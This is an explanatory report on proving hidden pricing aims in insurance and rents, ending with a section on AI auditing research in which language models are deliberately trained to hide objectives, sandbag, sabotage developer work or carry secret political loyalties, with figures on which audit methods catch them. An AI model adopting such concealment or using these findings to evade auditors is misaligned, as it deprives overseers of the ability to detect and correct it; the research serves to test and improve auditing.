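Allstate used the same history more moderately, asking for the department's records of the 2011 and 2012 review to show what officials had known when they approved the plan. The department refused to produce any documents at that stage, saying that the investigation existed to collect information from Allstate. Allstate had a reasonable point. If reviewers had seen a retention analysis and approved the plan anyway, the aim was not hidden from them. If they had seen only the relativities, their approval meant that the numbers looked acceptable, but it is little evidence of how Allstate had chosen them.

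Allstate added that no California statute or regulation expressly bans price optimization, and that the 2015 notice only gives the commissioner's view that the practice is unfairly discriminatory. The notice also required insurers to refile by August 2015 if their plans contained factors based on price optimization. Allstate did not refile, which is consistent with its position that it had nothing to remove.

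### Settlements without a ruling

The Farmers hearing was due to start in January 2019. Farmers agreed to mediation shortly before Christmas, but a full day of talks in February produced no agreement, and the judge set a new date of June 10. By then, experts for the department, the customers and Consumer Watchdog had all submitted written testimony that Farmers had used price optimization. Around June 6, Farmers and the customers reached a provisional settlement. In the spring of 2020, all the parties agreed on a joint request that the administrative law judge dismiss the state's case. At Consumer Watchdog's insistence, the request let the commissioner revive the case if the settlement fell through.

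The Superior Court gave final approval to the $15 million settlement in late summer 2020. It covered people who had been customers for nine or more years and held policies between August 18, 2015 and March 31, 2017, according to Tycko & Zavareei's *Harris, et al. v. Farmers Insurance Exchange, et al*. That period begins exactly six months after California issued its notice. At Schwartz's figure of $26 million to $29 million a year, the overcharge over those 19 months would be $42 million to $47 million, about three times the settlement.

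Allstate's hearing was at one point set for May 10, 2022. The two sides agreed to mediation early that year and settled days before the hearing. Allstate agreed to pay $25 million to a class of about 1.29 million policyholders, or roughly $19 each before any deductions. A federal court approved the agreement in May 2024, according to Tycko & Zavareei's *Federal Court Approves $25 Million Class Action Settlement Regarding Allstate Auto Insurance* (2024). The payment is about 2.4 percent of Schwartz's estimate, though the settlement may not cover the same years.

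Neither amount measures how strong the evidence was. The customers could have recovered nothing if a court had followed *MacKay*. Allstate faced fines of $5,000 to $10,000 for each violation, and Consumer Watchdog counted about 4.3 million violations. At $5,000 each, the fines would have exceeded $21 billion. No regulator was likely to impose that much, but a hearing might still have cost Allstate far more than $25 million.

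No judge or commissioner decided whether Farmers or Allstate had used price optimization. Schwartz and Cimini were never cross-examined at a hearing, and nobody tested Allstate's explanation about sequence and weighting at one. The courts approved the settlements without finding that either company had broken the law. The testimony remains the opinion of one side's experts, supported in Farmers' case by public documents.

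Allstate's settlement also created a new source of evidence. For ten years, the company must explain any relativity it selects that is more than 5 percent above the indicated one, so reviewers no longer have to notice the gap and ask about it. The same rule would have required Farmers to explain its persistency discount for four of the five coverages in Schwartz's table. The exception is bodily injury and property damage, where the excess was only 4.3 percent but customers spend much of their premium.

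An insurer could also avoid the rule by lowering relativities for customers who shop around instead of raising them for loyal ones. Suppose each group provides half its premium. The insurer gives loyal customers the indicated relativities, selects relativities 8 percent below the indication for the others, and raises its base rate by 4.2 percent to collect the same total. Loyal customers now pay 4.2 percent more than their indicated price, and the others pay 4.2 percent less. Allstate would not have to explain this, because no selected relativity is above the indicated one. To close this gap, the duty to explain would have to cover large departures both above and below the indication.

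### Lawsuits in other states

Policyholders also brought price optimization suits in Michigan and Illinois. Birrane and O'Day complained that Stevenson's lawyers had sued Allstate in several states on similar grounds, each time over rates the company had filed.

In Texas, customers alleged that Farmers charged them more than new customers for the same, or virtually the same, coverage and did not tell them about the lower rates. Farmers settled in 2019 for $52 million, more than three times what it paid in California, according to Lieff Cabraser's *Farmers Auto Insurance Rate Discrimination*. This kind of claim is simpler because a customer can support it by comparing a renewal bill with a quote for a new policy, without proving what the insurer was trying to achieve.

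Customers made a similar claim against Allstate in Texas soon after The Markup published its analysis of the Maryland prices, and their complaint cited that analysis. They alleged that Allstate charged long-standing policyholders more than otherwise identical newer ones. The case was still under way in February 2022.

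## Comparing prices across a whole market

The Texas policyholders who sued Farmers and Allstate compared renewal prices with new customers' prices, so they did not have to prove what either company intended. A regulator that can demand records from every large insurer can make the same comparison for millions of policies. British and Irish regulators did this for car and home insurance, and then limited what insurers may charge at renewal, whatever the insurers' reasons.

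### The British market study

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, published the final report of its study of both markets in September 2020. *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, by FCA economists Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), describes the study's findings, which were based on data from 24 legal entities. Most firms used complex techniques to identify the customers least likely to switch, and took this into account when setting prices. Some firms raised prices year after year for customers who renewed, a practice the FCA calls price walking.

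Average prices can hide this practice. From 2019 to 2021, UK motor customers paid about the same however long they had been with their insurer, although long-standing customers cost less to insure. Chan and colleagues therefore measured the insurer's expected margin:

(price − expected claims cost) / price

Suppose a new customer and a ten-year customer each pay £440, and the insurer expects claims of £352 from the first and £286 from the second. Its margin is 20 percent on the new customer and 35 percent on the ten-year customer. In the data for those three years, average margins in both home and motor insurance rose with tenure.

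Comparing margins controls for risk much better than comparing prices, but it relies on each insurer's own estimate of expected claims, and several firms changed how they calculated that estimate during the period. The margin also doesn't account for the cost of serving a customer. People who phone their insurer cost more to serve than people who use its website, so if long-standing customers phone more often, part of their higher margin covers that extra cost.

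The FCA estimated that 6 million policyholders paid high or very high margins in 2018. They would have saved £1.2 billion if they had paid the average for their risk, according to Credit Connect's *FCA outlines measures to tackle insurance loyalty pricing*. That is about £200 each. One in three of these policyholders was potentially vulnerable, according to Actuarial Post's *FCA sets out potential remedies for GI pricing*. The £1.2 billion includes more than the cost of loyalty, because the FCA attributed only some of it to harmful pricing practices.

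### A limit on the renewal price

Since January 1, 2022, a UK insurer may not offer a renewing home or motor customer a higher price than it would offer the same person as a new customer. The FCA calls the new customer's price the equivalent new business price. When the FCA proposed the rule, Willis Towers Watson (2020) noted that the comparison is with a new customer who uses the same sales channel.

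Suppose a driver bought a policy on an insurer's website six years ago, and the insurer's system now calculates a renewal price of £430. The insurer also prices the same driver, car, claims history and cover as if the driver were a new customer buying on the website today. If that price is £395, the insurer may charge at most £395 for the renewal. This is like rerunning an optimizer without the suspect input, except that the insurer does it for every renewal and only has to remove the driver's history as a customer.

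The FCA checks compliance in three ways. A senior manager at each firm must attest every year that the firm complies, or explain why they can't. Firms also submit pricing data broken down by tenure, and the FCA investigates those whose data suggest a breach. It also follows up other intelligence, such as a series of complaints about higher premiums at renewal. In June 2025 the FCA began consulting on whether to drop the form that firms use for the attestation.

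The FCA can establish a breach without finding out why a firm charged too much. If the driver's renewal price is £430 and the equivalent price for a new customer is £395, the firm has broken the rule, even if the cause was a programming error. Most of the breaches the FCA found were caused by errors. In one type, a system error kept a change in the customer's details from reaching the price calculation. A few firms had misunderstood the rules, but the FCA found no evidence of deliberate evasion. Chan and colleagues report that pricing errors are still common, though not unreasonably so, and that firms compensated the customers affected.

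When the FCA relies on the tenure data, it needs explanations from firms, because a margin that rises with tenure may mean that a firm is breaking the rule or only that its long-standing customers bought different products. In many cases the FCA accepted the firm's explanation. The data therefore help it decide which firms to investigate, while the two prices for a single customer can prove a breach.

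### What changed after the rule

Chan and colleagues evaluated the rule with data from 16 home insurers, which had about 80 percent of the home market, and 13 motor insurers, which had about 57 percent of the motor market. Each firm supplied records for roughly a tenth of its customers, from the start of 2019 to March 2024. The table shows average prices.

| | New customers, 2019–2021 | Existing customers, 2019–2021 | New customers, 2022–early 2024 | Existing customers, 2022–early 2024 |
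|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | £176.64 | £272.02 | £222.36 | £271.53 |
| Motor | £458.24 | £437.48 | £569.38 | £460.19 |

In home insurance, the price gap between existing and new customers fell from £95.38 to £49.17. In motor insurance, new customers had paid £20.76 more than existing ones, and this difference grew to £109.19. Chan and colleagues count both changes as successes, because existing motor customers are lower risks and had not been getting the benefit. Prices alone would not be convincing evidence that a narrower gap is a success in one market and a wider gap is a success in the other. But the margins support this reading. After 2022 they rose much less steeply with tenure in both markets, although they did not become completely flat.

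These comparisons don't show that the rule caused the change. Pandemic lockdowns had reduced driving and claims in the earlier period, and inflation raised repair costs in the later one. Every insurer also had to follow the rule, so there was no unaffected group to compare with. Chan and colleagues therefore compared firms by how much the rule required them to change. They grouped policies that had the same underwriter, intermediary, sales channel and type of cover. For each group, they used a regression to estimate how much the margin had risen with each year of tenure before 2022, controlling for policy and customer characteristics. They then tested whether prices fell more after 2022 in the groups where price walking had been steepest.

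Motor insurance prices fell by an average of £6.63 per policy, with a range of £0.68 to £12.59. The average fall was a little over 1 percent of the average premium. Across 27.9 million policies, it saved customers about £185 million a year, or £1.6 billion over ten years, compared with the FCA's forecast of £2.5 billion. Chan and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on average home insurance prices, where the FCA had expected savings of about £1.7 billion.

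The method assumes that prices in all the groups would have moved in parallel without the rule, as they did before it. But it measures only the difference between groups. The true saving is larger than £6.63 if firms that had never practiced price walking also cut their prices because of the new competition, and smaller if they raised prices because their rivals had stopped offering cheap deals to newcomers. The evaluation also can't show which customers gained. Some people who lost cheap introductory deals may have been poor, and some loyal customers who gained may have been rich enough not to shop around.

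### Lawful ways to charge loyal customers more

An insurer can follow the rule and still earn more from people who rarely switch. One way is brand cycling, which Chan and colleagues describe as a possible avoidance strategy. Suppose an insurer owns two brands and sells policies under the first for £400. Once that brand has plenty of customers, the insurer raises its price to £480 and starts selling under the second brand for £400. Customers who don't shop around stay with the first brand and pay £80 more than those who choose the second, even though each brand charges new and renewing customers the same price.

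Tiered pricing works similarly. The insurer renames its existing product "Silver", keeps its price, and launches a cheaper "Bronze" version with less cover to attract new customers. The price comparison site Go.Compare reported that the number of basic "essentials" car policies almost tripled after the rule took effect, though pressure on household budgets at the time may also have increased demand for cheap cover. The FCA intends to judge case by case whether such a strategy is valid or an attempt to avoid the rules. It would then be investigating motives again, which the price limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

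Firms can exploit the largest gap in the rule without creating a new brand or product. Chan and colleagues explain that people who are insensitive to price when they first buy are also more likely to renew. A firm that charges these people a higher margin from the start will therefore earn higher margins on its long-standing customers, on average, without breaking the rule. Although California's notice forbids it, this rule would allow the insurer in the earlier example to charge $750 in the first town and $828 in the second because drivers in the second town rarely leave, as long as new and existing customers in each town pay the same prices.

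### Ireland's narrower ban

The Central Bank of Ireland reviewed differential pricing in 2021, using almost 11 million policy records from 11 providers that held more than 90 percent of active policies. Since July 1, 2022, it has banned insurers from charging customers more at their second or later renewal than similar customers renewing for the first time. Ireland was the first EU country to introduce such a ban, according to the Government of Ireland's *Minister Carroll MacNeill welcomes the Central Bank’s Review of Differential Pricing Regulations*. Unlike the British rule, the ban still allows discounts for new customers, an exception meant to keep people switching.

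The Central Bank of Ireland's *Review of Differential Pricing Regulations* (2023) found that, in the last quarter of 2022, customers at every tenure paid on average between 94 and 99 percent of the equivalent first-renewal price, and concluded that all the insurers were complying. But an average of 96 percent could include some customers who paid more than the first-renewal price, so averages can't establish compliance for each customer.

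The review also divided the price each customer paid by the technical premium, the insurer's estimate of the full cost of covering and serving that customer. Like the British margins, these ratios depend on the insurers' own estimates of risk, but they do include the cost of service.

| | New customer | One year with insurer | Nine or more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, 2017–2019 | 0.89 | 1.02 | 1.35 |
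| Home, late 2022 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| Car, 2017–2019 | 0.98 | 1.09 | 1.25 |
| Car, late 2022 | 1.05 | 1.13 | 1.14 |

The gap between customers with one year of tenure and those with nine or more fell from 33 points to 9 in home insurance and from 16 to 1 in car insurance. About a quarter of the reduction in car insurance came from higher prices, relative to cost, for the one-year customers. The Central Bank attributed the remaining gaps to lawful causes, such as differences in the mix of business at each tenure.

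It also declared that loyal customers no longer pay a penalty, which is true only of the penalty that the ban covers. Home insurance customers who had stayed nine or more years still paid 20 percent more than new customers, relative to cost, because the new-customer discount remained.

### Evidence on tenure and price in the US

There is much less evidence on tenure in the US because regulators collect rate filings, which list relativities but seldom include what individual customers pay. The most quoted figures come from a 2012 study by the Texas Office of Public Insurance Counsel, a state agency that represents consumers. The study projected that a driver who had been with a car insurer for two to three years would save about 5.2 percent by switching, according to Online Auto Insurance's *Report Shows Auto Insurance Consumers Can Save by Shopping* (2012). ThinkAdvisor's *Proof that loyalty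 is for suckers* (2012) reported that the average saving was 19 percent after eight years and that almost 60 percent of drivers rarely or never shopped around.

Savings from switching are weak evidence that insurers charge loyal customers more for the same risk. Insurers estimate the same driver's risk differently, so a customer who compares several quotes will often find a cheaper one even if no insurer penalizes loyalty. Savings also grow with tenure, which is more suggestive, but drivers who have stayed eight years differ from those who have stayed two. They are older on average, for instance, and may have fewer claims. A test of the loyalty penalty would compare each renewal price with what the same insurer would charge an identical new customer.

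J. Robert Hunter of the Consumer Federation of America told Michigan Public (2015) that some insurers had charged loyal customers nearly a third more than others with the same risk profile. He was describing particular customers and gave no market-wide figure. More recent surveys measure only customer behavior. About 22 percent of Americans with car insurance and 19 percent with home insurance had looked for a new insurer in the previous 12 months, according to United Policyholders' *Worried about insurance rates*.

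The actuarial paper that Schwartz cited against Farmers is better evidence, because it compared claims with premiums and found that existing customers paid more than new ones for each dollar of claims. This fits a loyalty penalty, but it could also happen if insurers know less about new customers and underestimate their risk. The finding therefore doesn't show that insurers raised prices because existing customers were unlikely to leave.

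### Testing which objective fits the prices

With enough data, investigators can also test statistically which of two objectives better explains the prices in a market. Economists have done this for apartment rents. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to the managers of competing buildings. The US Department of Justice sued the company in August 2024, alleging a scheme to reduce competition among landlords. The case settled in November 2025.

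*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) compares two possible objectives for setting rents. One is to maximize each owner's own profit, and the other is to maximize the combined profit of all owners who use the same software. When a building raises its rent, some tenants move to other buildings. The second objective counts the gains of those buildings that use the same software, so it leads to higher rents.

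Calder-Wang and Kim's data cover annual rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019, with 37,216 buildings by the final year. They used conference surveys, press releases and social media to identify by hand which pricing software each management company used, and from when. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings that used the software charged lower rents and had fewer empty apartments than similar buildings that did not. One would expect this if the software reacts quickly to falling demand, but would expect the opposite if landlords were coordinating. In the recovery, users charged more and had more empty apartments, which fits both explanations. Higher rents alone therefore couldn't show that landlords were coordinating.

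To separate the two objectives, Calder-Wang and Kim first estimated how renters in ten cities respond to rents. The price elasticity was 3.26 for the typical apartment building but 1.30 for all the buildings in the data together, because tenants have fewer places to go when every building raises its rent. By the inverse rule described earlier, an owner of one typical building would choose a markup of about 31 percent of the rent. If all the buildings maximized their combined profit, the markup would be about 77 percent. Only some of the buildings use any one software product, so the joint markup for those buildings would lie in between.

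Subtracting each objective's predicted markup from the actual rent then gives the building's implied cost under that objective. In an invented example, two similar buildings charge $2,000 and $2,050, and only the second has neighbors that use the same software. The first objective predicts a markup of $600 for both, so their implied costs are $1,400 and $1,450. The second predicts markups of $600 and $650, so both have an implied cost of $1,400. If implied costs under the first objective are consistently higher wherever neighbors share software, that objective is probably wrong, because a neighbor's software shouldn't affect what it costs to run a building. The actual test uses a combination of market characteristics that should affect markups but not costs.

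The test produces a single statistic; a positive value favors joint profit, and a value above 1.96 is statistically significant. For 2009 to 2017, it was 2.93 for RealPage's users and 2.67 for users of its main competitor, Lease Rent Options. After RealPage bought that competitor, the statistic for all RealPage users in 2018 and 2019 was 1.48, too low to distinguish own profit from full coordination. The test found no significant evidence of coordination between users of the two products before the purchase.

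Under the joint-profit model, markups in 2019 were about $25 a month higher per apartment. Applied to 4.2 million apartments, this is about $105 million a month, or $1.26 billion a year. (The paper gives the annual figure as $1.5 billion, which doesn't match its monthly one.)

The conclusion depends on the demand estimates, which have changed. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) used elasticities of 4.79 and 1.93 from an earlier version of the study. With those figures, the markup for a single typical building would be 21 percent instead of 31. The test also assumes that unobserved costs are not higher where more buildings use the software. If the second building in the example cost $50 more to run and the data did not show it, the test would identify the wrong objective.

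Calder-Wang and Kim also treat each year's rents as a separate decision, although a landlord may leave an apartment empty in the hope of a better offer later. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol build on this point in a PYMNTS article, arguing that landlords gain less from coordinating when most apartments are full, because a building then has little room for tenants who leave its rivals. They suggest this could explain why the estimated effect is so small.

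A test between two objectives can show only which one fits the data better. Sharing data through the software might change rents even if landlords compete, and Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, are developing a method to separate that effect from collusion. A good fit also doesn't show that anyone told the software to maximize joint profit. Calder-Wang and Kim point out that software told to maximize each owner's profit could also recommend rents that are too high if it underestimates how strongly tenants react to rent. They had no access to the algorithms and say they can't determine the mechanism or whether it was legal. They suggest treating a positive result as a reason to investigate further.

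An insurance regulator could adapt the test to judge whether an insurer follows cost and caps large increases or maximizes profit using a retention model. The FCA's data already include prices, expected claims and renewals. The regulator would also need something that changes customers' willingness to leave without changing their risk, such as a cheap rival entering some towns but not others. The test could not distinguish between objectives that lead to the same prices, as maximizing renewals, premium and profit did for customers A and B.

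### What a renewal-price rule would catch in the US

The British rule would have prohibited part of Allstate's later plan in Ohio, under which many existing customers paid more than a new customer with the same characteristics. An investigator could have shown this by comparing the two prices, without obtaining a retention model or questioning an employee. The Farmers investigation in California was expensive and ended without a ruling. The British approach shifts much of the expense to insurers. Large firms that volunteered figures to the FCA spent an average of £4.6 million implementing the rule and another £0.5 million a year following it.

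But Farmers would have passed, because its longest-standing customers did get a discount, though a smaller one than its own cost analysis supported. To catch this, a regulator would have to compare prices with costs, as the FCA does when it examines margins by tenure. If a state required the same data from Farmers, it would see a higher margin on collision cover for the longest-standing customers and could ask why before anyone had seen an internal email.

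## Experiments on AI models trained to have a hidden objective

Nobody knows how often an investigation like the ones into Farmers and Allstate would find a forbidden aim, because no judge or commissioner has ruled on whether either company had one. AI researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to pursue an objective they have chosen. They keep the objective secret from a group of auditors, then compare the auditors' conclusions with the truth. This lets them count how often a method finds the objective and how often it raises a false alarm about a model that has no hidden objective. Researchers call such a model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

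A language model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into a response. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, which adjusts the weights to change its behavior. A reward model is a separate model that predicts how highly people would rate a response, and developers use its scores to train language models. Interpretability is the study of the calculations inside a model to work out what they represent. The reward model's score resembles the objective in an insurer's optimizer, but while the optimizer maximizes the objective it is given, a language model may learn some other aim that happened to earn high scores during training.

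### The first blind exercise

Most later work builds on an exercise that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published in March 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They wanted a model that would do whatever it believed reward models score highly, even if users would not want it. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as higher scores for recipes that include chocolate or for numbers with unnecessary decimal places. They then trained it to act on most of these biases, and finally not to reveal its objective when questioned.

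A model that adds chocolate to recipes may only have learned a habit. To test for a more general aim, Marks and colleagues left some of the biases out of the second stage of training, so the model had read about them but had never been rewarded for acting on them. The model still acted on them. The test is like watching an insurer set prices in a new state, where a habit and an aim would lead to different results.

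Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights are public. When they trained it on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers, the model also acted on five biases they had left out of the training. It did not do so when they trained it only to imitate high-scoring answers. Testing for the left-out biases therefore matters, because a model can learn the trained habits without learning the aim behind them.

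Marks and colleagues asked four teams to look for concerning behavior in their model and explain its cause, without revealing how they had trained it. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data all found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, attacking the model with unusual prompts, and using a sparse autoencoder, an interpretability tool that separates the model's internal activity into components, called features, that people can often label.

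The fourth team could only send queries to the model and read its responses, and it did not find the objective. Its position was much like that of a customer who can request quotes but can't see the insurer's filing. Only one team had such limited access, so the result can't show how much of its failure was due to access and how much to skill or luck.

Some unusual queries did work on this model. When Marks and colleagues had it write the user's next message instead of its own reply, 1.2 percent of the samples revealed something about the biases. When they had it continue a text about "the assistant", 11.4 percent did. Even at the lower rate, an auditor who took 100 samples would have a 70 percent chance of getting at least one revealing answer, but would still have to recognize it among the others.

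In the replication, both methods failed almost completely after the concealment training. Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature that activated when their model exploited a bias, but they ran no blind exercise, so it is unclear whether an auditor would have noticed it. Marks and colleagues had also trained their autoencoder on the synthetic documents, which probably made the relevant features easier to find.

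### Automated auditors

A human team can attempt such an exercise only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a repeatable version in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). It gave the same task to an AI agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective in 13 percent of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 percent. Searching the training data and using interpretability tools were both key to success. The agent may do worse on other models, because Anthropic had also used this exercise to develop it. Another Anthropic agent found seven out of ten behaviors planted in test models, but a person had to review the many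 suspicious conversations it produced.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested an automated auditor on a much wider range of models. They made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B by planting each of 14 behaviors in four ways. One behavior is subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another is giving only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers. Others are simpler, such as flattery. The auditor, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

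| What the auditor had besides ordinary conversation | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Queries | 35.5% |
| Summaries of test conversations run by Petri, another auditing agent | Queries | 30.9% |
| Many replies whose opening words a helper model had written | Queries, with control over how a reply begins | 51.6% |
| Many user messages written by the audited model | Queries, with control over the conversation format | 53.2% |
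| Many plain texts for the audited model to continue | Queries, with control over the conversation format | 58.0% |
| Replies produced after altering internal activity to encourage honesty | Weights | 22.3% |

The three best methods worked without access to the model's weights, but they required more control over the input than an ordinary chat window allows, and a helper model to write many varied prompts. Without the helper, they did no better than ordinary conversation. The five tools that used the weights helped with some models and hurt with others, and the gains and losses roughly canceled out.

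The auditor often failed to use what its tools gave it, so this doesn't mean that the weights contain less evidence. One planted behavior was to write code that passes impossible tests by hard-coding the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of programming competitions, but the auditor kept asking generic questions about coding and puzzles. The Petri summaries helped it find a tendency to defer to users who were wrong, which it identified in 41 of 64 attempts with the summaries and 17 without them. But they also distracted it from an excessive concern for animal welfare, which it found in only 37 of 64 attempts with the summaries, compared with 60 without them. A state reviewer who asked for all 79 items in the NAIC's guide to predictive models could have the same trouble.

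A stronger auditor would probably do better. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) tested nine models on the related task of reading 22 records of AI research projects and judging whether someone had sabotaged the work. Generally more capable models were better at identifying how the sabotage worked, and the correlation stayed between 0.82 and 0.89 whichever model was left out. However, the records came from only ten projects, so small differences between models mean little.

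### Methods that work on one model and fail on another

In AuditBench, the auditor's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behavior into the model. They trained half the models on documents describing the behavior and the other half on conversations demonstrating it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Averaged across all tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3 percent of attempts on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training. It succeeded in 22.2 percent of attempts on the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training.

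The best single method, giving the model plain text to continue, found more than 80 percent of behaviors learned from documents. Its overall rate of 58.0 percent implies that it found only about 31 percent of those learned from demonstrations. The difference makes sense because a model that has read descriptions of its behavior is likely to repeat them when it continues a text. In the hardest group, nine of the 12 additional tools lowered the auditor's success rate compared with ordinary conversation alone, and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

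Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found similar differences in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained three families of models to use a fact while refusing to reveal it. The fact was a secret word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender. They then asked a smaller model to guess the fact. Supplying the opening words of the trained model's reply, such as "My secret is:", led to a correct guess more than 90 percent of the time for the instruction and the user's gender. It mostly failed for the secret word, because fine-tuning had strongly suppressed that English word. Asking for the word in another language worked notably better.

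Interpretability helped the guesser less than these openings did. To check that it really helped, Cywiński and colleagues extracted the same kind of information from the original models, which had no secret. This information gave the guesser no benefit, except a small one for the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. An insurance investigator could run a similar control by testing for price optimization at an insurer known to set prices by a fixed formula.

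In an earlier draft of the same study, interpretability seemed far more effective at finding the secret word because the training examples were all about the secret, which left an unnaturally strong trace in the model. Cywiński and colleagues corrected this by adding ten times as many unrelated examples.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) investigated how much such choices matter. The researchers trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. Within each family of models, they adjusted the training so that the quirk appeared about equally often. They then used activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. An investigator working from these descriptions identified the quirk 41.1 percent of the time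 on average, but only 16.3 percent of the time for models that had learned it by imitating other trained models' answers. The rate was 10.8 percent when the researchers had blended the quirk into the data for an ordinary stage of training, which is closer to how an unwanted behavior might arise in practice.

Mixing in unrelated examples did not reliably make the quirks harder to find, contrary to what earlier work suggested. The ranking of training methods also varied by quirk and between the two base models. A high success rate on a single set of models with planted quirks may therefore reflect how the researchers trained the models more than how well the auditing method works.

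Szablewski and colleagues usually got their best results by comparing a trained model with the original. Two more methods of this kind, introduced in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, have since been tested on *AuditBench*. One compares the two models' weights, and the other compares the probabilities they assign to possible next words. An auditor of a new model may have no clean version to compare it with, but insurance regulators can sometimes get a clean version of an insurer's rates by ordering it to refile them without optimization.

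Another approach is to train a model to describe behaviors it learned during fine-tuning. Anthropic introduced introspection adapters to do this in April 2026 and found that they also work on models fine-tuned in very different ways.

### What the auditor already suspects

Access to a model is less useful to an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of three sizes to promote a particular politician's interests only under narrow conditions. They tried five fixed sets of queries, written for auditors with different amounts of prior knowledge. The table combines all seven models they tested this way, including some whose training data contained only a small share of planted examples.

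| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate for any method on any model |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The conditions that trigger this loyalty | 0% |
| The politician who benefits | 17% |

None of the 3,150 responses in the first three rows revealed the loyalty. The 17 percent is five responses out of 30, so the true rate for that method could be much higher or lower. Still, knowing the beneficiary helped more than knowing the trigger.

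Insurance regulators usually have an advantage here because they already suspect a specific aim. Louisiana, for example, asked Allstate about retention. It would probably have learned much less by asking only whether anything about the plan was improper.

### False alarms

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behavior, so an auditor is not penalized for always reporting one. In practice, false alarms could make a method useless. Suppose ten of 1,000 models have a hidden objective, and an auditor flags six of them along with 10 percent of the 990 clean models. Of the 105 models flagged, 99 are clean. An insurance regulator who screens thousands of relativities for signs of customer inertia faces the same problem.

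Two blind exercises included clean models, with very different results. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) prepared five models at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, together with outside partners. Two of the models were sandbagging, or performing below their real ability on some tests. The other three were clean but had harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and flagging all three clean ones. Flipping a coin for each model would have classified 2.5 correctly on average.

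The auditors then received another 80 hours and permission to train the models. They found the sandbagging model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It also improved some of the clean models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding its ability. Developers could still use this training to remove sandbagging, even when they can't tell which models are doing it.

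*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results. The researchers trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and added two clean models. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor then had two hours to examine the results. The auditor classified all five models correctly, which would happen one time in 32 by flipping coins. But this was an easy case, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

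The agent's report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but this evidence disappeared when the agent averaged and summarized thousands of conversations. The clean models also misbehaved at times, which made the averages look alike. The human auditor succeeded by reading the conversations with the worst scores. The averages in Ireland's review of insurance prices have the same weakness.

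A model with no planted loyalty can appear more loyal than one trained to have it. When Lamerton and Roger gave Petri both the politician's name and the triggering conditions, their smallest trained model behaved loyally in 40 percent of the conversations, while the original version of that model appeared loyal in 70 percent. These rates are imprecise because each model had only 20 conversations, but an auditor who tested only the trained model would have mistaken ordinary behavior for evidence of a planted loyalty.

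### From planted objectives to real ones

Planted objectives may be easier to find than real ones. Researchers usually plant them with a short round of training on a single theme, which can leave a clear trace. An objective that develops gradually over a long training process may be spread more widely through the model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that researchers should check whether a model with a planted objective remains as capable as the original, because a damaged model is a poor stand-in for a real one. Its survey of earlier work lists five useful measurements, of which Marks and colleagues had reported only one, how often their model showed the planted behavior.

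Planted objectives may also be harder to find than accidental ones. Taylor and colleagues trained sandbagging directly into their models, so the models never had to reason about it in writing. A model that worked out such a strategy on its own might leave written reasoning that an auditor could read, though it might also adapt to the auditor's attempts to expose it. In some of these experiments, models were deliberately and thoroughly trained to hide what they were doing, and a model that acquired an objective by accident might not have had similar training.

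The auditors' situation is artificial too, because they know that someone has probably planted something. This gives them a reason to keep looking, and the researchers can tell them whether they have found it. Outside an experiment, an auditor who finds nothing can't tell whether the model has no hidden objective or the search was too weak. An auditor who finds something odd can't check it against a known answer either. Even in AuditBench, the auditor could find a real quirk of the original Llama model and get no credit because the researchers had not planted it. The success rates are therefore better for comparing methods on the same models than for estimating how likely an audit is to find a hidden objective in a deployed model.

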